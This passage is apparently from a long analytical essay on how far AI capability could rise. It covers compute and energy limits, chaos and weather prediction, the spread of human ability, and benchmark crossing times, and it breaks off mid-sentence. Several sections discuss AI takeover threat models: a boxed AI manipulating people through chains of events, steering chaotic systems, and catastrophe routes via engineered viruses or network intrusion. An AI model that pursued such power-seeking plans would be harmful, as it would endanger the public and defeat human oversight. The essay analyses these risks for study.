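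These are good reasons to make regulators explain themselves, and for most software they seem sufficient. They are weaker where a mistake would be irreversible, because a free society usually lets people try things and corrects the harm afterwards. Developers are also much better placed than outsiders to produce the evidence, since they have the models and can test them, but they bear the expense. Help Net Security reported OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company also complains of a "real competitive cost" from pausing when it can't tell whether its rivals follow similar rules.

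One compromise is to let the burden of proof depend on capability. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposes that an international authority inspect and audit projects above a high capability threshold, and that projects below it be free of licences and audits. Developers would then have to justify systems above the threshold, while anyone who wanted to restrict a system below it would have to justify the restriction. This is sensible as long as the threshold is lower than the level at which systems become dangerous, so somebody has to estimate that level. OpenAI now suggests setting such thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Regulators can use perplexity to rank two language models, but not to tell how good either would be at seizing power.

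## How far away are the limits that physics and chaos set?

Capability has no agreed unit, so people who ask how far AI could go before physics stops it usually measure computing instead. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. They count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They call the piece a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods.

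| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | 13 |
| Better chips | 6 | 19 |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | 5 | 24 |
| More chips, with all the energy of the sun | 9 | 33 |

Software makes up more than half of the total possible on Earth, and its figure is the least certain in the table.

### How the software figure came about

The calculation starts with the computing a human brain does while a person grows up and learns, roughly 10²⁴ operations. The three authors compared this with the training of an AI system that would be about as useful as a brain for each operation it performed. They chose GPT-6, which did not exist yet, and assumed that its training would take 10²⁹ operations, because that would make the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. On these assumptions, a person learns with 100,000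 times less computing than the AI system, so software could improve by 5 orders of magnitude just by matching the brain's learning efficiency. They added another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, which gives 9 to 17, and took the midpoint, 13.

OpenAI has since released a model called GPT-6 Astra, but we can't infer from the name how much computing went into it. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that chip supply might allow a training run of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ operations by 2030, so a model released in 2026 probably used less than 10²⁹. If the true figure were 10²⁷, the 5 orders of magnitude would shrink to 3 and the midpoint would fall from 13 to 11. The assumption also equates each of the machine's operations with one of the brain's, which could be wrong by more than 2 orders of magnitude in either direction.

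A later and longer report, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, replaces GPT-6 with a hypothetical system that can do all AI research by itself. It assumes 10²⁸ operations for training and arrives at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. It also explains where the improvements on the brain are supposed to come from, as seven factors that multiply together:

- The brain gets too little data for its size (10 to 100,000 times).
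- People spend little of their time learning what their job requires (3 to 10).
- Teaching material could be much better (3 to 300).
- Software is free of the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals (3 to 100).
- A designer could combine the best of the variation between people (3 to 10).
- The learning algorithm itself could improve (3 to 30).
- Copies could exchange their internal states instead of talking (3 to 10).

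Multiplying the low ends gives about 7,300, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 90 trillion, or roughly 14. Forethought considered 14 extremely high, suspected that it had counted some gains twice, and cut the upper figure to 10 orders of magnitude.

Only the first factor is backed by much calculation, and the other six are guesses. A rule of thumb for training language models calls for about 20 pieces of data per adjustable connection. By that rule, the brain, with about 10¹⁴ connections, should see 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data, but at one a second it sees only 10⁹ in thirty years. One a second is a very low count for a creature with eyes, though, and a higher count would make the factor smaller. The largest improvement in training efficiency Forethought found on record is 2 orders of magnitude in three years, so even the bottom of Forethought's range is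 far outside anything observed.

### Landauer's limit

The estimate for chips has a better foundation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always costs energy. A bit can be 0 or 1, and resetting it to 0 leaves one possible state where there were two. Thermodynamics allows this only if the surroundings take up some heat, at least kT ln 2 for each bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that is

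1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Davidson and colleagues consider a chip that works with 8-bit numbers. Each operation takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits, plus a few more in intermediate steps. Rounding to 10 erasures per operation gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Their figure for current chips is 10¹³ operations per joule, which is below the limit by a factor of 3 million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

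Chips of the present kind can provide only about 2 of those, according to an Epoch AI estimate that they cite. The rest would need a technology that nobody has built. The calculation also leaves out the energy a chip uses to move data between memory and processor, which in practice is a large part of the total. But Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle go beyond it.

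If the human brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Forethought assumes, and runs on 20 watts, it does 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That is five times better than the chips but still about 600,000 times short of Landauer's limit. Nobody knows how many operations a brain really does, but even if the true number were a thousand times higher, its energy efficiency would still be 600 times below the limit.

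The last two rows of the table are estimates of available energy. Data centres use 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of that when Davidson and colleagues wrote, so AI's share of the world's electricity was 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. They suppose that this share could grow a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these would increase the energy available to AI 300,000-fold. Collecting all the energy the sun emits would multiply that by another billion. These figures are fairly uncontroversial as physics, but they are little evidence of whether anyone would build solar panels on that scale to run chips.

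### Why more computing need not mean more capability

Each new generation of GPT models has used very roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. At that rate, 13 orders of magnitude amount to six and a half generations. Nobody knows how much those generations would improve the models, or whether each would bring as large an improvement as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The first few might bring most of the possible gains, or an important ability might appear only with the fifth.

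The forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million times more effective compute, or three generations' worth, might provide 1,000 times as many copies of a system, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company with 30,000 copies at the level of a top expert would then have 30 million better ones. The gap between each of these and the top expert would be about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one. An engineer could measure the number of copies and their speed, but there is no scale of ability on which to measure the factor of three.

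Forethought's model assumes that every doubling of effective compute will keep improving capability as much as it has in the past. Forethought calls this arguably aggressive, because developers may have to spend much of their computing on producing good training data, though it could prove too cautious if somebody finds a better architecture. Using past returns to calculate how far capability could rise would beg the question, because sceptics doubt that those returns will hold up. The estimate is good evidence that computing won't run out soon, but not of much else.

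For some tasks we can work out what extra computing buys, and beyond a certain point it buys almost nothing.

### Chaos

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) look to chaos theory for tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. In a chaotic system, any uncertainty about the present grows exponentially with time. You could calculate the future if you knew the exact state and laws, but with approximate knowledge you can't predict it even approximately for long.

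*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses school geometry to work out the clearest case, a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces between three round posts, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from the next. If your estimate of the ball's position is slightly off, the ball hits the curved post at a slightly different place than you predicted. The surface there faces in a slightly different direction, so your prediction of the angle at which the ball leaves is wrong by twice that difference. By the next post, the error in position is at least 2 × 5/2 = 5 times as large, and after N bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5ᴺ.

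Start with an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces it is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.024 metres,

which is more than the radius of a post, so you no longer know whether the ball will hit the next post or miss it. Starting more precisely doesn't help, because quantum mechanics then makes the ball's velocity less certain. No amount of intelligence gets past this.

A human player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about 3 bounces. A superintelligence with atomic precision is a million times more accurate, but it can predict about 12. Each further bounce requires five times the precision, so the number of predictable bounces grows only logarithmically with precision.

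The same rule applies to forecasts of the weather, with days in place of bounces. If errors double every 1.5 days, a thousandfold improvement in measurement is worth about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. It buys

10 × 1.5 = 15 more days of forecast.

To gain another 15 days, you'd have to improve the measurements another thousandfold. The doubling time is realistic. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives 33 to 37 hours for several AI weather models, in line with older estimates from physics-based models. But the gain depends on the doubling time. A thousandfold improvement adds 10 days if the doubling time is one day, and 50 days if it is five, the figure an early climate model gave in the 1960s.

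This logarithmic return levels off only when you reach atoms, or run out of money for instruments. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested in 1969 that the atmosphere is worse than that, because small swirls of air change faster than large ones, so a smaller error also grows faster. Suppose that an error takes 7 days to spread from storms to whole continents, 3.5 days to spread from clouds to storms, and half as long again at each smaller scale. However small the error is at first, it reaches the continents within

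7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days.

The numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a real limit on prediction can arise. If the atmosphere behaves this way, even perfect thermometers on every square metre of the planet would not make a detailed forecast for next month possible.

Many things in chaotic systems are still predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find similar patterns that people have missed, though in some chaotic systems even the averages drift unpredictably.

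### Where the limit on weather forecasts stands

Useful forecasts of large-scale weather now reach about nine or ten days ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a traditional limit of two weeks and newer estimates, from physics-based simulations, of 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. The paper's own experiment seemed to extend the limit much further.

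The researchers used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how much each number in the starting conditions had contributed to the error. Then they adjusted those numbers slightly and ran the forecast again, over longer and longer periods. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the error at ten days fell by 86 per cent. In 61 forecasts optimised over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

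The method works only when the weather being predicted is already known, so nobody can use it to forecast next week. Vonich and Hakim meant it as an existence proof. On average, their changes to the starting conditions were about as small as ordinary measurement errors, so if such conditions lead to a good forecast for a month, chaos can't rule out month-long forecasts. But the changes might make up for faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim ran a different model, Pangu-Weather, from the same starting conditions, the error on day four fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

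In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim cast doubt on their own interpretation in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the ten-day error by 76 per cent, almost as much as adjusting the starting conditions did (79 per cent). Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced it by 87 per cent. A model with that much freedom can fit one particular fortnight without capturing anything true about the atmosphere, which statisticians call overfitting. Vonich and Hakim say they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins, and that they are now less certain that the 30-day forecasts reveal a longer natural limit. Some of the improvement does look real. When they kept only the changes to the starting conditions that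 helped both models, the error fell by 31 per cent in GraphCast and 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that these models lack the mechanism that is supposed to set the limit, which is another reason to be careful with evidence from them. In a physics-based simulation, a tiny error grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in the AI models it grows at the same steady rate as a large one. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar failure in four recent models that produce probabilities instead of single forecasts.

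Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air. They tested this on a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced moments, forecast them well and had no butterfly effect. Models trained on all the variables, at the finest time steps, had something very like a butterfly effect, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. Apparently the AI models learn how small motions influence large ones on average, and so avoid the errors that come with simulating the small motions.

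So an experiment inside GraphCast can't rule out that small errors limit forecasts of the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim had suggested that such errors may matter little there too, if they barely affect the large-scale weather, but that question is still open. It makes no practical difference yet because, as Sidik reported in the magazine *Eos*, forecasters' measurements are still too coarse for the butterfly effect to be what limits their forecasts.

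On most of these estimates, a superintelligent weather service might double the range of today's best forecasts, but none implies that it could multiply the range by ten. But older claims about limits in this field have been badly wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an estimate that forecasting from past data would require about 10³⁰ years of records. The AI models that now rival the physics-based ones trained on about 40 years. The estimate applied only to a method that searches the records for near-identical weather.

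### Controlling what nobody can predict

Even if the limits on prediction are as tight as Heninger and Johnson think, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that they don't show that AI is safe. If chaos is everywhere, plans need prediction, and chaotic systems can't be predicted, then humans shouldn't be able to achieve much either, yet they have built cities and gone to the moon. To argue from chaos to safety, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities there are, which would also mean that human science is almost finished.

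The essay's other reply is that an agent can often control a system that it can't predict. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically if you let it go. But it will stand upright if you shake its support fast enough.

Pinball shows why this works. Predicting 12 bounces takes atomic precision because the error grows fivefold with each bounce. If a player could see the ball and correct its path after every bounce, the error would never grow more than fivefold, however long the game went on, and the player would only need to forecast one bounce at a time. Real players can't do that, but experts do something similar. According to Heninger, they catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that brings it back, so it spends little time in the chaotic part of the table.

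A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that someone who knows the state of a chaotic system well enough can steer it with very little force, because small causes have large effects in such a system. Other commenters point out that the controller has to keep intervening, since the intended effect of a single push doesn't last, and that an opponent who reacts faster can cancel the effect with much less intelligence.

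Control also requires sensors that measure the system in time and equipment powerful enough to change it. Weather is a good test because people have long wanted to control it. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) describes Project Stormfury, in which aircraft seeded hurricanes with silver iodide to try to weaken them, and a Japanese programme that aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050. Researchers still work mostly with simulations. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) applies a method for finding small, effective pushes to a simulated cyclone, and says it is the first to do so. It notes that earlier work could not reliably find pushes that exploit chaos. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) studies small, well-timed nudges in a toy model, and acknowledges that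 real interventions such as cloud seeding involve physics the model leaves out.

People usually deal with the weather by building roofs, which is easier than steering storms. A roof works in any weather, so the builder doesn't need a forecast. An AI system could likewise choose plans that work however the unpredictable parts turn out, and this possibility weakens the argument from chaos more than any scheme for steering storms does.

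### Which of these limits could keep AI below the danger threshold?

Landauer's limit almost certainly couldn't. Take the company with 100,000 copies of a human-level expert, each running at ten times human speed. If its software got as much out of every operation as a brain does, the copies would need

10⁵ × 10 × 10¹⁵ = 10²¹ operations a second.

Chips that do 10¹³ operations per joule would need 100 megawatts for that, which a single large data centre can draw. At Landauer's limit it would take about 33 watts. So if a group of that size could pass the danger threshold, better chips aren't needed. The obstacle is software, and the software row of the table was the one that rested on guesses.

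Chaos rules out some ways of passing the threshold. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story in which an AI system locked in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, setting off a chain of events that no human could follow. If the behaviour of the people in that chain is chaotic, the system can't know where it leads. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are unpredictable in this way, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder. But AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) says this is clearly false of all human behaviour, since we can predict some of it long in advance. Chaos theory doesn't establish how much of human affairs no forecaster could predict, so that has to be measured.

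Other routes to catastrophe need much less foresight. An engineered virus spreads even if its maker can't predict where any particular person will be next month, and someone who breaks into a computer network can watch what happens and respond. Limits on prediction make such plans less certain to succeed, but not impossible.

Unpredictability can help the defenders too. One LessWrong commenter suggests that people base decisions on high-quality random numbers, which no AI system could predict, however intelligent. A power company could schedule its security inspections this way. This would raise the danger threshold for plans that depend on knowing the defenders' next move, as long as the AI system could not access the computer that stores the schedule.

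## Does the spread of human ability show how much room lies above it?

The physical limits on computing are too remote to show where progress will stop in practice. Differences between people provide evidence from closer to the human level. If tiny differences between brains produce large differences in ability, better designs might far exceed human ability. But if people already cover most of the range that any mind could reach, the most able people may be close to the limit.

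### Two pictures of the human range

*My Childhood Role Model* by Yudkowsky depicts intelligence as a line. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein stand near the left end, the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. Yudkowsky puts the two humans close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences between them, while both differ much more in design from a chimpanzee.

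When he showed the diagram at the Singularity Summit in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". In this second picture, people are spread along much of the line. Some who accept this picture conclude that there is little room beyond Einstein, but the line could just as well continue past him.

Brain anatomy supports putting Einstein next to the village idiot on Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence, but it doesn't support the long stretch to the right of both. Yudkowsky filled the right-hand end with imaginary minds, such as a brain the size of Jupiter, and he admits that this is generalising from fiction.

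The two men may also have had different scales in mind. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes how well a mind performs from how much effort it would take to build. Two brains with similar anatomy would probably take similar effort to build, but they can perform very differently. An extreme example is a brain-dead person's brain, which often has much the same architecture as a living person's.

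AI Impacts finds that the range of human performance is wide compared with the range below it. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. Neither figure purely measures ability, since good researchers attract better colleagues and equipment, and the exam can't distinguish among the entrants who scored zero. AI Impacts also does not address how far performance could extend above the human range.

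Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* disagree about how much human ability varies. One puts the gap in chess between Magnus Carlsen and the median person at 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median person and a dumb one. Another thinks people can differ by a factor of ten at most. A third suggests that the spread depends on the task, because people seem to differ more at specifically human activities, such as programming or writing fiction, than at things animals also do, such as finding a path through a maze.

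### What follows from a narrow range, or a wide one

If human ability spans only a thin band on a long scale, a ceiling inside the band or just above it would be a coincidence of the kind discussed earlier, unless the ceiling is what makes the band thin. When every pupil in a class scores between 95 and 100 on an arithmetic test, their abilities may still differ a lot, because nobody can score above 100.

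The shape of the distribution helps to tell these cases apart. If people were close to a ceiling, they should cluster near the top. But *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* points out that on many cognitive tasks, the median practitioner is often much closer to a beginner than to the best. In chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives ratings of about 800 for a beginner, 1,500 for an average player and 2,882 for the best human on record. The average player is 700 points above the beginner and almost 1,400 below the record. Most players are therefore far from any ceiling, though the few at the top may be near one.

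A wide range of human ability seems to favour the argument for risk. If nearly identical brains perform so differently, small changes must have large effects, and engineers might find more such changes. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) adds that if Einstein is as far above an average person as an average person is above a mouse, evolution made an enormous advance in a short time. Intelligence might then resemble the hydrogen bomb, very hard to invent but easy to make bigger. The essay also raises the objection that improving chess programs and self-driving cars had taken a great deal of work.

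AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* suggests that human ability could range widely partly because some people carry more harmful mutations than others. New ones arise every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean that adding a random part would make it better. The article therefore rejects the inference that because human brains are similar, human ability must span a narrow range that AI will cross very quickly. If harmful mutations explain most of the range, the most able people may be those with the fewest, and they may already have much of the ability that the human design allows.

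How much they have used depends on the number of faults. Suppose there are N possible faults, each person has an even chance of carrying each one, and every fault does the same amount of damage. The average person then has N/2 faults, with a standard deviation of √N/2. Someone with no faults at all would be

(N/2) ÷ (√N/2) = √N

standard deviations above average. The most able of eight billion people would be a little over 6 standard deviations above average. With 100 possible faults the limit is 10, so that person has covered more than half of the distance. With 10,000 the limit is 100, and they have covered about a sixteenth.

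The physicist Stephen Hsu reaches a figure like the second one. According to Slate Star Codex, he calculates that genetic engineering could in principle produce people 100 standard deviations above average. This assumes that the benefits of removing faults keep adding up far beyond the level of anyone who has ever lived. The same reasoning applied to height would predict people too tall for any skeleton to support. So the mutation account can't show that the best humans are near the limit of the human design unless we know how many faults there are and how they combine. It also has no bearing on what other designs could do.

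### Why IQ can't measure the room above us

At 15 IQ points to a standard deviation, Hsu's people would have an IQ of 1,600, though Slate Star Codex puts it at about 1,000. Neither number has a clear meaning, because IQ scores are based on rank. Test designers give a test to a large sample, rank the people who took it, and assign scores that form a bell curve around 100. An IQ of 130 means scoring higher than about 98 per cent of the population. An IQ of 190 would mean one person in a billion, and 205 would mean one in about 780 billion, several times the number of people who have ever lived.

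The IQ scale has no meaningful zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. If everyone became twice as good at reasoning overnight, test designers would rank them again and reset the average to 100. Humanity could therefore move much closer to the ceiling on intelligence without any change in the scores.

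Individual tests do have a ceiling. A commenter on *How More Knowledge Is Making Us Dumber* notes that standard IQ tests can hardly distinguish between people beyond the range their designers calibrated them for. But this ceiling comes from the questions, and harder ones would raise it.

Biological scales have the same problem. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size, is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract (5 units against 2), but smaller if we divide (a factor of 3 against 5). *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* objects, more basically, that graphs of exponentially growing intelligence need a single ordering of minds for the vertical axis.

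### How long machines took to cross the human range

Because there is no scale, AI Impacts counts years instead. For each task, its researchers look for the year a program first performed like a human beginner and the year one first matched the best humans.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | 38 |
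| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (professional level) | about 20 |
| Classifying photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The chess series starts with a rating of 800 from a graph in a 1999 book, whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find. It ends when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2,902, above Garry Kasparov's 2,851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a 1997 match, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating. Using 1997 as the end date would give a span of 40 years.

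AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) uses the year in which Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television as its start date. Part of the evidence that the program could play is that IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points after shareholders saw it. The end date is that of a match between the program Chinook and the world champion, Marion Tinsley, whom Chinook never beat. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because he had cancer.

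The dates for Go come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) and rely on informed guesses about the early programs, because those programs rarely played in tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its starting level on conversations with people who write programs for the game. Its end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a player who had finished about 13th in that year's world championship series, so the dates don't cover the top of the human range.

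The human range for labelling photographs is mostly guesswork, so the task may not be the major exception it appears to be. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses five people, the researchers and some friends, as its beginners, and one practised annotator, who got 5.1 per cent wrong, as its expert. Nobody competes at this task for a living, so a champion might do much better. At the other extreme, Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* describes programs that look for an eye disease in photographs of the retina. They started just below the level of specialists in 1996 and matched them only in 2016. Johnson says this took about ten years, but on these dates it took twenty.

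*AI Performance on Human Tasks* tries to answer the same question for several tasks but largely turns to a different one, partly because some programs had been tested only against experts. Without a record of when machines passed beginners, we can't calculate how long they took to get from beginner to expert level.

A crossing time is the width of the human range divided by the speed of progress, and speed varied a lot. If computing power doubled every two years, chess programmers got 24 doublings during their 49 years, or about 17 million times as much computing power. They needed so much partly because, as a commenter on Slate Star Codex explains, early programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth, and the work grows exponentially with depth. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead takes 35 times the work, or about ten years of doublings.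 Better programs skipped most of the bad moves. Go programs improved gradually for decades. Then, with a better method, they went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating the champion Lee Sedol within about six months.

Even a perfect measurement of the width of the human range would reveal little about the room above it. The range is wide in both draughts and chess, where machines took 38 and 49 years to cross it, but the two games had very different amounts of headroom. In 2007 researchers proved that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so Tinsley, who held Chinook to six draws, was probably close to the ceiling, at least against strong opponents. In chess, programs went on improving for years after they passed the best humans.

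### Newer estimates from benchmarks

Language models attempt many tasks, so researchers can now estimate how long AI takes to cross the human range on many tests at once. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* adds groups of people to an index of AI models, as if each group were another model. On technical and scientific tests, average people score 0.55, graduates working outside their own field 1.54, experts in the field 2.54 and top performers 4.53. Models reached the average score in late 2022, the graduates' score in early 2024 and the experts' score in 2025. If the trend is linear, they will reach the top performers' score in October 2027, about five years after they reached the average. The same progress took decades in chess and Go.

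On this index, the top performers are as far above the experts as the experts are above average people. But most groups have only two to four scores. The top performers have two in the table of technical tests, one of them from a single three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When the lab also included common-sense tests, the average person ranked above the experts, because average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for humans and hard for machines.

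Its follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), therefore uses four scales. As of late August 2026, models were probably above every human group in scientific knowledge, about level with skilled generalists at long computer tasks, and above average people but below experts at abstract puzzles. On current trends they would match experts at puzzles in spring 2027 and pass the top performers by mid-2028. But only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist, and the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. In four of its ten runs, the best models are below the average person at puzzles.

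Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find a similar mixture. AI systems have passed expert scores on many well-specified tasks, while humans keep decisive advantages in novel problems, long-horizon reliability and learning from few examples. This fits an explanation that Slate Star Codex considered for why AI can be slow to cross the human range: a machine far above us in some skills and far below us in others can average out within that range for years. The slow crossing would then be due to uneven skills, and the human range could still be narrow.

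### What evolution shows about returns to brains

Another way to estimate the room above human ability is to ask whether improvement was slowing when evolution produced us. Yudkowsky argues that it wasn't. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the later steps should have taken far longer. But evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also assumes that the two steps were similar in size, which nobody can check without a scale of intelligence.

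Yudkowsky's argument from energy avoids that difficulty. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19 per cent. If more thinking brought little further benefit, natural selection would favour using less energy, and brains would shrink. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and their organisation was probably improving too. Yudkowsky concludes that extra thinking continued to bring enough benefit to justify the energy it used.

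Evolution selects for intelligence only when it leads to more surviving children. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of the far end of human intelligence, had one child. Growth in human brain size also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and some people with unusually large heads were born without endangering their mothers, so Yudkowsky accepts that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains. A sceptic could infer that the returns to larger brains had levelled off, though only for the problems our ancestors faced.

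Brains also face constraints that, as Carlsmith noted, computers don't. The human brain uses 20 of the body's 100 watts, so doubling its consumption would require a fifth more food every day. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and nerve signals take longer to cross a larger brain. These constraints could have stopped brains from growing even if larger ones would have been far more capable, so the size brains reached doesn't limit machine intelligence.

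Larger brains would not necessarily have been far more capable. Brain size correlates only weakly with IQ, at about 0.3, which accounts for 9 per cent of the variation, and childhood nutrition may explain part of the correlation. Von Neumann's exceptional ability evidently didn't require a brain twice the normal size. Yudkowsky also points out that some people already have brains 25 per cent larger than average, so an increase of that size can't automatically produce superintelligence. If large gains are possible, most probably come from better brain organisation, and fossil skulls provide little evidence about that.

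The coincidence argument also claimed that the first species to evolve the ability to build a civilisation is likely to be only barely able to. This fits the dates badly, since *Homo sapiens* is some 300,000 years old and farming began about 12,000 years ago. If people had adequate brains for most of that time, something other than intelligence was missing, such as a stable climate or a large enough population, and our ancestors may have been well above the minimum. Even if the claim is right, it only places us near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation and doesn't show how much higher intelligence can go. It does rebut the idea that evolution had long enough to bring human intelligence close to a maximum.

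### How much of the gap is culture?

Humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to catch termites. If a brain four times as large, with some better wiring, made that much difference, another improvement of the same size might produce something as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most of the difference to accumulated culture instead, much as Grace did with Alice and Bob. Without that culture, a clever person can starve in a place where the locals live well.

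A small model shows how powerful this effect could be. Suppose that each generation discovers 10 useful techniques and passes on a fraction r of everything it knows. The stock of techniques settles at

10 ÷ (1 − r).

Suppose each generation adds 10 units of knowledge. If the young learn half of what the old know, the stock of knowledge levels off at 20 units. If they learn 90 per cent, it reaches 100, and if they learn 99 per cent, it reaches 1,000. Making everyone twice as inventive would only double these numbers. A slightly better talent for imitation could therefore account for most of the difference between two species. In that case, the Moon landing would be poor evidence that greater individual intelligence brings large gains.

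The advantage that came from accumulating knowledge would also be hard to repeat. Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that a species crosses that threshold only once. We already keep most written knowledge, so a machine that remembers every book gains less of an advantage over us than the first language users gained over their rivals.

He replies that humans may be only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold. People can't copy skills into one another, but AI systems might be able to. He considers the objection that the first 1 per cent could matter more than the other 99, and answers that the printing press came long after speech and writing but still seems to have brought larger returns than either. The small model supports his reply, because going from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies the stock by another ten. But the model assumes that every technique is equally useful, and in practice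 people may lose mostly the ones they no longer need.

Culture can't explain the whole gap, because an animal needs a suitable brain to take part in culture. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees that could pass skills directly from brain to brain, and thinks they probably still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years. Culture also doesn't easily explain the differences between people who share it. Von Neumann's colleagues had read the same journals and worked in the same institutions, but he did things they couldn't.

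## What happened after machines passed the best humans in games and mathematics?

Chess programs overtook the best human players about twenty years ago and have kept improving, so chess offers a long record of machine progress beyond human ability. In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen led the human rankings with 2,804 points, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura followed with 2,792, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*. The leading program had 3,792 points in May on the blitz list of CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who play chess programs against one another.

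These points are Elo ratings, the scale on which every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten. If one player is d points ahead of another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

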